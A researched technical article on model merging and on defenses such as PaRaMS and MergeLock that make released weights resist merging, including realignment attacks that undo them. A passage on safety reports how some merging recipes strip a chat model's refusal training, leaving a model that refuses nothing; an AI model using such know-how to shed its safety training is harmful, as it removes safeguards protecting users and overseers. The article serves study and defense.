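# Releasing AI models whose weights are built to resist merging

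## How released models are merged, and what an unmergeable model must do

An unmergeable model is a neural network whose published weights work normally on their own but fail when someone combines them with another model's weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a network learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone who downloads two related models can usually combine their abilities by doing arithmetic on their weights. This practice, called model merging, requires no further training and very little computing. Since March 2025, several research groups have proposed ways to publish weights that resist merging. Most of them want to protect intellectual property, and some also want to stop users from getting around a model's safety terms.

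Merging works best between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most start with a public base model, which a large organization has trained on broad data, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on examples of a particular task. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, has many fine-tuned versions, including LLaMA-2-7B-CHAT, which holds conversations and declines harmful requests, and WizardMath-7B, which solves school mathematics. Both keep the base model's architecture, so each weight in one has an exact counterpart in the other, and anyone can add or average the two sets of weights number by number.

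Merging is common. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) report nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) estimates that merging produced roughly 30 percent of the models on the site's leaderboard of open language models.

### Averages and task vectors

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights, which is sometimes called a model soup. In *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems*, a review of merging methods, Ruan, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that averaging suits models that share a base and differ only in their training settings. It doesn't account for conflicts, such as when a weight has to go up for one model and down for another.

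Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, brought the base model into the calculation. Subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights, and what remains is a task vector, a record of everything that fine-tuning changed. To merge several models, add their task vectors together, multiply the sum by a number called the merging coefficient (λ), and add the result to the base model:

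merged weights = base weights + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here τ₁ is the first model's task vector, τ₂ the second's, and so on. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. With several, the person merging tries different values of λ on held-out examples and keeps the best. A common variant gives each task vector its own coefficient. If those coefficients add up to one, the base model cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models.

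The method works surprisingly well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, including recognizing cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and then merged the resulting specialists. Merged pairs kept an average of 98.9 percent of the accuracy each specialist had on its own task, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 percent. The same group also tested subtraction. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent with almost no loss of fluency.

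Later methods mostly edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, determines whether the net change to each weight is positive or negative, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE deletes a random portion of each task vector, as much as 90 percent according to Ruan and colleagues, and scales up the rest to compensate. AdaMerging learns the merging coefficients instead of setting them by trial and error.

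An experiment on language models shows how little computation merging takes. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) merged the two LLaMA descendants described above. Before merging, the chat model refused 78 percent of 50 forbidden questions and solved 18 percent of 50 mathematics problems, while WizardMath refused 22 percent and solved 52 percent. The best merge, which used DARE and TIES together, refused 86 percent and solved 50 percent, so it largely kept the strengths of both models. Every merge took less than two minutes on a single data-center graphics processor, and the slowest took under thirteen minutes without one.

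### Why adding weights works

It isn't obvious that merging should work. Neural networks contain many nonlinear steps, and averaging two working computer programs byte by byte would produce garbage. The usual explanation is geometric. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in space, and the height at that point is the loss, which measures the network's errors. Training moves the weights downhill toward a region of low loss, called a basin. Two models in the same basin can be averaged without leaving it.

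Researchers make this precise by drawing a straight line between the weights of two models, A and B. Each point on the line is (1 − λ)A + λB, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and λ = ½ gives the plain average. The loss barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints. Some papers use a weighted average instead, which makes no difference when the endpoints have the same loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and every mixture on the line works about as well as they do.

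Models from one base tend to be linearly connected. Crisostomi describes an experiment by Frankle and colleagues that underlies much of the thinking here. Frankle's team trained two copies of a network from the same starting point, showing them the data in different random orders, then repeated this with the copies separating later and later in training. Copies that had shared an early stretch of training ended up linearly connected. Models fine-tuned from the same base share much more, because they have all of pretraining in common. However, other researchers have found some fine-tuned models with a barrier between them.

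Explaining why the abilities add up takes more than geometry. The best clue in Ilharco and colleagues' data is that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles to one another, so adding one barely disturbs what another has changed. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal signals of a model with two task vectors added are also roughly additive, matching the sum of the signals in two models with one vector each. Crisostomi derives the effect from a simplified case in which fine-tuning is a single step of gradient descent over all the data. The task vector is then exactly that step, so adding task vectors amounts to one step of training on all the tasks at once. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the equality is only approximate.

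All of these accounts depend on the weights lining up, so that the thousandth neuron has roughly the same role in both models. Shared pretraining normally guarantees this, but a network can compute its outputs without it, and a defender can exploit that.

### Many weight settings, one function

Take a small network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, adds a bias b₁, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each hidden neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. Now list the hidden neurons in a different order. If P is the matrix that does the reordering and Pᵀ the one that reverses it, the new weights are

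W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Because σ treats each neuron separately, reordering the neurons before σ gives the same result as reordering them after it. The second layer then undoes the reordering, so the output is the same for every input even though the weights have changed, possibly by a lot.

A toy example shows how this affects merging. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and uses the ReLU function σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the weights are 1 and −1 in both layers, the output is σ(x) − σ(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 in both layers, but the output is still x. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

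Larger networks have an enormous number of such copies. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that ResNet50, a standard image network, has about 10^55109 reorderings that leave its function unchanged, compared with their estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

Reordering is the most restricted kind of change that preserves a network's function. The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, allows much broader changes. Its attention layers move information between positions in a text, its feed-forward layers process each position separately, and both add their results to a running list of values called the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort the transformer's function-preserving changes into four classes in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, with each class containing the one before.

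| Class | What it does to the weights | Where a transformer permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders units | Neurons in the feed-forward layers |
| Semi-permutation | Also splits a unit into weighted parts | Attention heads; feed-forward layers that use ReLU |
| Orthogonal transformation | Rotates or reflects a list of values, keeping lengths and angles | The residual stream |
| Invertible map | Applies any matrix that has an inverse | Inside each attention head |

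The last row follows from how attention works. Each attention head compares two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys, and only their product matters. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves that product unchanged. The same method works on the pair of matrices that produce the head's output. A transformer's publisher can therefore choose among infinitely many sets of weights that behave identically.

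### Git Re-Basin and its limits

Averaging two networks that began training from different random weights normally produces a useless network. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this happens because the networks' neurons are in different orders, and that most trained networks would share one loss basin if their neurons were sorted into a common order. Git Re-Basin was the first convincing demonstration of this.

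Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of finding the right order. The most practical, weight matching, looks for the reordering of model B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of model A. The algorithm works on one layer at a time because solving for all layers at once is computationally intractable. It holds the other layers fixed, finds the best pairing of neurons for that layer (a problem with well-known fast solutions), then moves to another layer and repeats until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes from seconds to a few minutes. The group used it to connect two separately trained ResNets with no loss barrier on CIFAR-10, a small-image benchmark.

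The paper reported several limits to this result. The ResNets had to be much wider than usual, with many more units in each layer. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, matching removed only 67 percent of the barrier. Networks early in training did not connect. The group also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect, which suggests that the single basin results from how people train networks rather than from the networks themselves.

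*BUMP* (2026) reports that the original result held only for networks with one kind of internal normalization and 16 to 32 times the normal width. It also reports that Jordan and colleagues soon extended the result to networks with other kinds of normalization or none. As Crisostomi explains it, they realized that averaging distorts the typical size and spread of a network's internal signals even when the neurons match, and that resetting the size and spread repairs much of the damage.

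Transformers were harder to merge. Theus and colleagues trained pairs of small image transformers from different starting points and measured a barrier of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 for the plain average. The best reordering they could learn for the residual stream reduced the barrier to 0.45, and also allowing rotations there reduced it to zero. For two small language models in the style of GPT-2, the corresponding figures were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41. The additional symmetries therefore matter in practice, although some barrier remained between the language models. These models had six layers, and the best results required some training on data, which weight matching does not.

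In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that sufficiently wide networks can be merged without reordering their neurons. Two ResNets of 32 times the normal width lost 2.7 points of accuracy when averaged directly, and 5.1 points when averaged after weight matching. Even shuffling the neurons at random before the merge did little harm. To lower the loss barrier as well as the accuracy loss, they had to rescale the merged model's confidence. These results suggest that shuffling would not protect such wide networks from merging. But the experiments cover only small image tasks and extremely wide networks, and the barrier of 4.35 between Theus and colleagues' language models suggests that transformers of ordinary shape are far from being mergeable without reordering. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) gives a similar summary of the field: separately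 trained networks typically fail to connect in their raw weights, but often connect after accounting for the symmetries.

A defender can reverse what Git Re-Basin does by taking a fine-tuned model that shares a loss basin with its siblings, moving its weights far from theirs with a change that preserves its function, and publishing the result. But anyone with a suitable reference model can then use Git Re-Basin to align the published model with it, in minutes and without data.

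### Why a developer would want to prevent merging

The main concerns in this literature are money and credit. Wei and colleagues consider a company that spends money fine-tuning a model, then publishes the weights under a license to show what the model can do. Someone else ignores the license and merges the weights into their own model, gaining the specialist skill for almost nothing. The papers call this person a free-rider. Merging also hides where the skill came from. Copied software often contains recognizable passages, but merging blends the weights so that none need match the original, and the free-rider can present the merged model as independent work.

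The other motive is safety. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is a change to the weights like any other, so a merge can dilute it. Cong and colleagues found some evidence of this when they merged the chat model into WizardMath. With plain task arithmetic, the merged model refused 76 percent of the forbidden questions when the chat model's share was 0.7, 58 percent at 0.5, 32 percent at 0.4 and 12 percent at 0.1. With TIES, however, it refused at least 54 percent at every share, and with DARE and TIES together it refused between 72 and 86 percent.

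This result only weakly supports a general claim that merging erodes safety, because it comes from 50 questions and one pair of models, and the test counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. It does show that the outcome depends on the merging recipe, which the person doing the merging chooses. Someone who wants a model that is good at math and refuses nothing therefore has an easy way to get one. Whether unmergeable weights would help here depends partly on licensing and governance.

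### Why marking the weights was not enough

Developers already had ways to mark a model as their own. A watermark is a signal hidden in the weights, and a fingerprint is a secret prompt to which the model gives a fixed, improbable reply. Cong and colleagues put one of each into the chat model before merging it with WizardMath. The watermark made the model identify itself when run at full numerical precision. It appeared in 98 percent of tests before the merge, but in fewer than half after every merge that kept at least 70 percent of both parents' skills. The fingerprint, called Instructional Fingerprint, survived all of those merges intact. Other watermarks steer the choice of words as the model generates text. Merging doesn't affect them, but whoever downloads the weights controls that step and can leave it out.

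In *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) found Instructional Fingerprint less robust than Cong and colleagues had. It almost vanished when the marked model made up half of the merge or less, even where the merged model still performed well. The two groups put the fingerprint in different models (Yamabe and colleagues' main test used WizardMath), which may partly explain the disagreement. In Cong and colleagues' own tests, the fingerprint also disappeared completely under task arithmetic when the marked model's share was 0.3 or lower, though they did not count those merges as good ones.

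MergePrint, the replacement, repeatedly simulates a weak merge while embedding the fingerprint. It shrinks the owner's task vector to a tenth of its size, adds it to the base model, and trains the weights until even this weakened version gives the secret reply. The procedure takes less than ten minutes. The fingerprint survived when the marked model contributed only 10 percent of a merge, and it survived most merges of up to seven models, though one TIES merge erased it. It offers no protection against distillation, in which a thief trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, because ordinary questions never elicit the secret reply.

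Fingerprints now work fairly well against merging, but Wei and colleagues object that they can only detect a merge after the fact. The owner must find the suspect model, get access to it, query it, and then have a way to enforce a claim. That doesn't help if the free-rider is anonymous or keeps the merged model private. And if the worry is a model that has lost its refusals, proof of ownership comes too late to help.

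### What a defense has to achieve

Prevention requires two things of the published weights, and Wei and colleagues write both down as formulas. Call the original weights θ and the protected weights θ′. First,

f(x, θ) = f(x, θ′) for every input x

which means that the protected model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Second,

accuracy(merge using θ′) ≪ accuracy(merge using θ)

where accuracy refers to the protected model's own task. For a legitimate user the first condition is stricter than necessary. Unchanged standalone accuracy, the score of the model used by itself, would be enough, and this looser version is the one to hold every defense to. The second condition concerns merged accuracy, and it says nothing about the free-rider's own task. A defense may ruin that as well, or leave it alone.

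The second condition is harder to meet because the defender doesn't know which model the free-rider will merge in, by what method, or with what coefficient. The two conditions also conflict somewhat. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 and no other model returns the protected weights unchanged, and those must work perfectly. But performance must collapse as soon as the free-rider changes the coefficient or adds another model in a way that would otherwise be useful.

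Whether a defense succeeds also depends on who is attacking it. In the usual threat model, the free-rider has downloaded the protected weights and can inspect and alter all of them. The free-rider also has a model fine-tuned from the same base, which is a reasonable assumption because so many developers start from the same few public models. They have enough computing power to merge the models but not to retrain or distill one. The defender can change the protected weights freely before release but has no control over them afterwards.

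The assumption about computing power helps the defender most. The first condition requires the defender to publish a working model, and anyone with the means to train can teach another model to copy what it does. A defense of this kind can therefore block only merging, which takes little computing power. Even there the free-rider has an advantage, since the base model is public and they already have a copy. The first defense, which shuffles neurons and rescales attention heads, has to hold up against someone who knows roughly where every weight used to be.

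## Shuffling neurons and rescaling attention heads (PaRaMS, March 2025)

Wei and colleagues posted the first defense designed to prevent merging in March 2025 and presented it that October at ICCV, a computer vision conference. They named it PaRaMS, for parameter rearrangement and random multi-head scaling. The defense is post-hoc, meaning that the developer applies it to the weights after fine-tuning, with no data or further training. The developer shuffles the neurons in each feed-forward layer and rescales the weights inside each attention head. Both changes preserve the model's function but move its weights far from those of the base model.

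### Shuffling the feed-forward layers

PaRaMS applies the neuron reordering described earlier to every feed-forward layer. It replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is the permutation matrix, and the layer's output stays the same:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Applying P before σ gives the same result as applying it after, and PᵀP is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The last bias, b₂, doesn't change because the layer adds it after W₂Pᵀ has restored the original order.

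To see how shuffling neurons breaks a merge, suppose a network with two inputs computes relu(x₁) − relu(x₂). Its first neuron reads x₁ and has an output weight of 1, and its second reads x₂ and has an output weight of −1. Swapping the neurons produces a copy that computes the same function, but its first neuron reads x₂ with an output weight of −1, and its second reads x₁ with an output weight of 1. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives two neurons that both compute relu((x₁ + x₂)/2) and have output weights of zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. Even with the original output weights, it would be useless, because both neurons now depend only on the sum of x₁ and x₂.

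The shuffle also disrupts task arithmetic, which subtracts the base model's weights before combining models. A protected model's task vector contains both the small changes from fine-tuning and all the weight changes caused by the shuffle. Adding a fraction of that vector to the base model gives a network partway between two incompatible neuron orderings.

Any choice of P would preserve the function. Wei and colleagues choose the one that puts the shuffled weights as far as possible from the base model's. Writing θ_base for the base model's feed-forward weights and P(θ) for the shuffled fine-tuned ones, the squared distance is

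‖θ_base − P(θ)‖² = ‖θ_base‖² + ‖θ‖² − 2 θ_base · P(θ)

Shuffling a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so the first two terms are fixed and the distance is greatest when the inner product is smallest. The developer scores every pairing of a base neuron with a fine-tuned neuron by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.

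Git Re-Basin's weight matching is the same problem with the sign reversed. Ainsworth and colleagues had to approximate the answer because the best shuffle for one layer of their networks depended on how other layers were shuffled. In a transformer, the hidden neurons of each feed-forward layer connect only to that layer's own matrices, so the developer can find the best shuffle for each layer separately. Anyone trying to undo the shuffling can also work on each layer separately.

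### Rescaling the attention heads

In an attention head, the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values at each position in the text or image, and W_O is the head's output matrix. The head computes attention scores from QKᵀ, converts them into weights that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the result by W_O.

PaRaMS draws two random diagonal matrices, A and B, for each head. A diagonal matrix multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and leaves the others alone. The method replaces Q with QA, K with KA⁻¹, V with VB and W_O with B⁻¹W_O, by changing the weights that produce them. Everything cancels:

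(QA)(KA⁻¹)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

(VB)(B⁻¹W_O) = VW_O

These formulas follow Wei and colleagues' conference supplement. The preprint puts A on the other side of Q, where it wouldn't cancel.

Averaging a rescaled head with the original breaks the cancellation. If a query coordinate and a key coordinate are both 1, their product is 1. Rescaling by 10 turns them into 10 and 0.1, whose product is still 1. But averaging these with the original values gives 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is 3.025. For any positive factor a, the merged product is (2 + a + 1/a)/4 times the original. A factor of 2 inflates it by only 12.5 percent, so the disruption depends on drawing some large or very small factors. A real head adds up dozens of these products, each inflated by a different amount, and then exponentiates the total, so the merged head can put most of its attention on the wrong positions.

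### Tests on image classifiers

The main experiments used ViT-B/32, a small transformer from OpenAI's CLIP family of image models. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on seven datasets covering car models, aerial scenes, satellite images, house numbers from Street View (SVHN), traffic signs, handwritten digits and textures. They then protected one model, merged it with another by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.8, and measured accuracy on both tasks, repeating this for every combination.

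Merging failed for every pair of models. In the mildest case, protecting the model trained on traffic signs lowered the merged model's accuracy on textures from 67.82 percent to 2.66 percent. Standalone accuracy didn't change, because the shuffling and rescaling are algebraically guaranteed to preserve a model's outputs.

The next table shows one pair under four merging methods. The protected model reads house numbers, and the free-rider's model recognizes cars.

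| Merging method | House numbers, no defense | House numbers, PaRaMS | Cars, no defense | Cars, PaRaMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 97.23% | 10.53% | 67.53% | 0.55% |
| Plain average | 95.36% | 9.69% | 71.87% | 0.36% |
| TIES | 96.27% | 9.18% | 75.28% | 0.47% |
| AdaMerging | 83.82% | 7.82% | 73.51% | 0.55% |

Random guessing would score about 10 percent on the ten digits and 0.5 percent on the 196 kinds of car, so the merge destroys the free-rider's own skill as well as the one they wanted to take. AdaMerging did no better than the other methods, even though it learns its coefficients from unlabeled examples. Adding DARE to each method didn't help either, and the pattern was the same on two other CLIP models.

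Changing the merging coefficient made little difference. With the satellite model protected, merged accuracy stayed below 25 percent for every coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8, compared with at least 60 percent for ordinary merges. At a coefficient of 1, the base model would cancel out, leaving the protected weights plus the free-rider's task vector. Fine-tuning changes are small, so the merged model would probably keep much of the protected skill. But the free-rider's changes would be added to the wrong neurons, so the merged model would be no more useful than the protected model on its own.

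Wei and colleagues also merged up to seven models, with the handwritten-digit model protected. On ViT-B/32, the accuracy of ordinary merges fell from about 85 to 63 percent as they added models, while accuracy stayed at 6 or 7 percent in merges that included the protected model.

Either half of the method can ruin a merge on its own. On ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, merges with a protected car model averaged 5.90 percent with shuffling alone, 10.92 percent with rescaling alone and 4.99 percent with both. Shuffling seems to account for most of the effect, although the differences between such low scores are small.

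Wei and colleagues checked the explanation by comparing each layer's output in a merged model with the average of its two parents' outputs at that layer. The match was much closer in ordinary merges than in protected ones. This fits the idea that PaRaMS moves a model out of the shared loss basin, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't measure the loss between the two models.

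Another group, Wang, Yang and colleagues, reproduced the main result in *Model Unmerging* (2025), which tested PaRaMS on ViT-B/32 as a baseline for their own defense. When they protected the house-number model and merged it with each of seven others, average accuracy over the two tasks fell from 88.9 to 15.3 percent. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025), which also proposes a competing defense, reports an average drop of only 30.76 points for PaRaMS. This is hard to reconcile with the drops of more than 65 points in the other two sets of results, and it suggests that the size of the effect depends on the setup.

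### Image generators and language models

Wei and colleagues next tried PaRaMS on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. They downloaded versions that others had fine-tuned to draw particular subjects, and merged them to combine the subjects in a single picture. Protected models still produced clear pictures on their own, but once merged, they produced something close to noise. The researchers used CLIP to score how well 1,000 images per prompt matched the text. The score was 0.3416 for the ordinary merge and 0.1277 for the protected one on a prompt about mechanical animals in a ruined desert city, and it fell from 0.3386 to 0.0820 on a second prompt.

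The language test used Llama 2, fine-tuned to classify text on the Emotion and Twitter datasets. The free-rider's model was a Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. When the group merged full sets of weights, accuracy on Emotion fell from 97.6 percent without the defense to 21.4 percent with it, and accuracy on Twitter from 95.3 to 35.8 percent.

The defense was much weaker for adapters. Many developers publish an adapter, a small update that users add to the base model, instead of a full fine-tuned model. In LoRA, the most common kind, the update to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. An adapter has no hidden neurons to shuffle, so Wei and colleagues applied only the rescaling, multiplying one thin matrix by random factors and dividing the other by the same factors. Merged accuracy fell from 96.1 to 52.7 percent on Emotion and from 95.2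 to 61.2 percent on Twitter.

Even these figures overstate how well the defense works, because the rescaling disrupts a merge only if the free-rider combines the thin matrices separately. Anyone who multiplies them together first gets exactly the original update, because the scaling factors cancel, and can then merge it as usual. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) makes a broader objection, that post-hoc defenses like PaRaMS rely on cancellations between pairs of matrices in a full transformer and so do not suit releases that consist of an adapter alone.

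Llama 2 raises a second difficulty, with the queries and keys. Like many language models, it uses rotary position embeddings, which record a word's position in the text by rotating its query and key. The rotation mixes two coordinates at a time. If the two have different scaling factors, a₁ and a₂, some terms in the attention score pick up an uncancelled factor of a₁/a₂ or a₂/a₁. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes to queries and keys remain safe, namely scaling or rotating each pair of coordinates as a unit. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reaches a similar restriction. This restriction doesn't apply to values and outputs, because the rotation doesn't affect them.

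PaRaMS as published draws a separate factor for every coordinate, which would change Llama 2's outputs. But Wei and colleagues report the same standalone accuracy with and without the defense, 99.8 percent on Emotion and 99.7 percent on Twitter. Their code may use one factor per pair, or the changes may have been too small to affect the classifications. The exact equality promised for image models therefore doesn't automatically hold for Llama 2, though a developer can easily fix this by giving both coordinates in a pair the same factor.

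### Putting the weights back

The discussion so far assumes that the free-rider merges the protected weights unchanged. Wei and colleagues also tested a realignment attack, in which a free-rider who knows how PaRaMS works tries to reverse it before merging. The attack requires only the protected model and the public base model.

For the feed-forward layers, the free-rider solves the developer's assignment problem again, this time looking for the order that brings the protected weights as close as possible to the base model's. For the attention heads, they look for the factor that best matches each rescaled coordinate to its counterpart in the base model. If w is the list of base weights that produce one query coordinate and w′ the protected list, the best factor in the least-squares sense is

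a′ = (w · w′) / (w′ · w′)

If the developer multiplied the coordinate by 10, w′ is roughly 10w and a′ is about 0.1. The matching key coordinate needs the inverse factor, about 10. The same procedure recovers the scaling of the values and outputs.

The attack works because fine-tuning barely moves the weights. In a ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned to recognize scenes, Wang and colleagues found that the query and key weights were an average distance of 0.3 from the base model's before PaRaMS was applied and 20.1 after. Almost all of that distance therefore comes from the defense, so an attacker can use the base model to work out where each weight belongs.

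Wei and colleagues protected the SVHN model, assumed the free-rider had models for the other six tasks, and set the merging coefficient to 0.3. Without a defense, merged accuracy was 84.13 percent. PaRaMS reduced it to 7.12 percent, and realignment raised it to 80.32 percent, recovering about 95 percent of the lost accuracy. In later tests on eight tasks, Wang and colleagues found an even fuller recovery, with average accuracy after realignment always within 0.3 points of the undefended figure.

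### Dropping a tenth of the weights

Wei and colleagues responded by adding a third step. After shuffling and rescaling, the developer sets a random 10 percent of the weights to zero. The model no longer exactly matches the original, but its standalone accuracy on SVHN fell only slightly, from 97.46 to 96.33 percent. Reordering or rescaling the remaining weights can't recover the missing ones, and merged accuracy after realignment reached only 64.35 percent.

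This is a real improvement, but the merged model still reads 64.35 percent of house numbers correctly. The free-rider has recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

The zeros also look easy to repair. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so the deleted ones stand out. After realignment, the free-rider knows which base weight belongs in each gap and can copy it in. This permanently loses only a tenth of the changes from fine-tuning, and DARE routinely deletes far more than that from a task vector with little effect. Wei and colleagues' realignment doesn't include this step, so their result is better read as the score of one attack than as a limit on what a free-rider could recover. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a more general attack in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* and restored merges with the dropout version to 79.00 percent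 on SVHN, against 83.25 percent without any defense.

### Does the defense still deter?

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that realignment bypasses PaRaMS, but argue that the defense remains worthwhile because the free-rider has to know about the method and solve optimization problems to defeat it. (They make a similar argument about distillation, which also got through in their tests, at 82.27 percent.)

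The optimization needed to undo the shuffle is not much of an obstacle. On the group's own workstation, merging two ViT-B/32 models took 1.59 seconds, applying PaRaMS took 57 seconds, and fine-tuning a new model took 2.57 hours. Wang and colleagues point out that undoing the shuffle means solving the same assignment problem, but minimizing where PaRaMS maximizes, so it should take about as long as applying it. A free-rider who spends a minute or two on realignment still saves hours of training. Wei and colleagues' threat model assumes someone with too little computing power to train or distill a model, but that person would easily have enough for realignment.

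The free-rider also doesn't need much inside knowledge. The method and its code are public, and a merged model that scores at chance strongly suggests that something is wrong with the weights. The free-rider doesn't have to work out which models are protected, because they can run the realignment on every model. On an ordinary fine-tuned model, it should leave the neurons in place and give scaling factors close to one. Guo and colleagues likewise applied their own attack to every model in a merge.

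PaRaMS can plausibly stop only casual merging by people who run standard tools on whatever they download and give up when the result is broken. A company that wants to make copying less convenient may find that worth a minute of computing. It is much less useful for safety, because one person who realigns the model can upload the repaired weights for everyone else to merge in the usual way.

Both steps are weak because they leave the parts of the model recognizable. A shuffled neuron keeps all its weights, and a rescaled coordinate keeps the same proportions among its weights, so each still resembles one part of the base model. Wang and colleagues concluded that a stronger defense would have to mix the coordinates within each attention head, so that none has an obvious counterpart in the base model.

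## Multiplying attention weights by secret matrices (MergeLock, September 2025)

Six months after PaRaMS, Wang and colleagues posted a second post-hoc defense, MergeLock. It multiplies the weights in every attention head by random matrices that only the developer knows, without changing the model's outputs, and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. Besides protecting intellectual property and safety training, the group wanted to protect privacy, because someone could merge a maliciously trained model into a released one to extract personal information from its training data.

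### Why the defense moved to attention

Feed-forward layers allow few function-preserving changes because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. A developer disguises the first neuron by adding the second to it, then subtracts the second after the ReLU. The values going into the ReLU are now 0 and −1, both come out as 0, and the subtraction gives 0 where the original network had 1. Reordering the neurons avoids this problem because it doesn't mix their values.

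An attention head has no nonlinear step between its queries and keys, or between its values and output matrix, so any invertible matrix applied to one side of either pair can be cancelled by its inverse on the other. Wang and colleagues also chose attention because it looks much the same in most transformers. Feed-forward layers vary more, and some include gates or send each word to one of several subnetworks.

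*Functional Equivalence in Attention* cites a theorem that, for almost all weights, the only changes that preserve a plain attention layer's output are multiplying by invertible matrices of this kind and reordering the heads. MergeLock therefore already uses nearly the full range of output-preserving changes, so a developer can't disguise attention more strongly by choosing a more general matrix.

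### How the matrices cancel

Take one head, with queries Q, keys K, values V and output matrix W_O. MergeLock draws two secret invertible matrices, A and B, and changes the weights so that Q becomes QA, K becomes K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, V becomes VB and W_O becomes B⁻¹W_O. Then

(QA)(K(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

(VB)(B⁻¹W_O) = VW_O

PaRaMS is the special case in which A and B are diagonal. The transpose on A⁻¹ makes no difference when A is diagonal, but it does in MergeLock. Wang and colleagues' formulas omit it for the key biases and the output weights, so anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to put it back.

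Merging a locked model with an unlocked one can change which key an attention head weights most heavily. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), and suppose a head compares the query (1, 2) with two keys, (0, 3) and (5, 0). The scores are 6 and 5, so the first key gets more attention. Locking changes the query to (3, 4) and the keys to (6, −3) and (−5, 5), but the scores stay the same. Averaging the locked vectors with the originals gives the query (2, 3) and the keys (3, 0) and (0, 2.5). The scores are now 6 and 7.5, so the second key gets more attention. If the head applies softmax directly to the scores, the second key's share rises from 27 to 82 percent.

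### Building the matrices

The developer draws new secret matrices for every head in every layer. Each is a product of three parts, A = RPD. Wang and colleagues include R, a matrix of random numbers, to make the result unpredictable; P, a permutation, to break the correspondence between coordinates; and D, a diagonal scaling matrix, to push the weights farther away. R probably achieves most of this alone, since shuffling the columns of a random matrix gives another random matrix.

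Random square matrices are almost always invertible, but some are close to non-invertible, and their inverses contain very large numbers that magnify rounding errors. The paper relies on the algebra to guarantee the accuracy of locked models used alone and has no table of scores for that case, so a developer would be wise to test a locked model before releasing it.

As with PaRaMS, the algebra for the queries and keys fails in the many language models that use rotary position embeddings. Some matrices still work, but they have far fewer free numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* counts 128 free numbers for a head with 128 coordinates, compared with 16,384 for a general matrix. Many language models also save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that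 these query heads must use the same secret matrices.

Neither restriction affects the models that Wang and colleagues tested. But for a typical recent language model, the lock on the queries and keys would be only a little more complicated than the scaling in PaRaMS.

### Tests on merged models

The main experiment used ViT-B/32 with the seven image datasets from the PaRaMS tests plus SUN397, which has about 109,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Wang and colleagues locked one model, merged it with each of the seven others by task arithmetic, and averaged each merged model's accuracy over its two tasks. Locking the SUN397 model reduced the average over all seven pairs from 78.1 to 3.8 percent.

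The table gives these averages for each protected model. "Realigned" means that the researchers tried to undo the defense before merging.

| Protected model | No defense | MergeLock | MergeLock, realigned | PaRaMS, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN397) | 78.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 77.8% |
| Cars | 77.7% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 77.4% |
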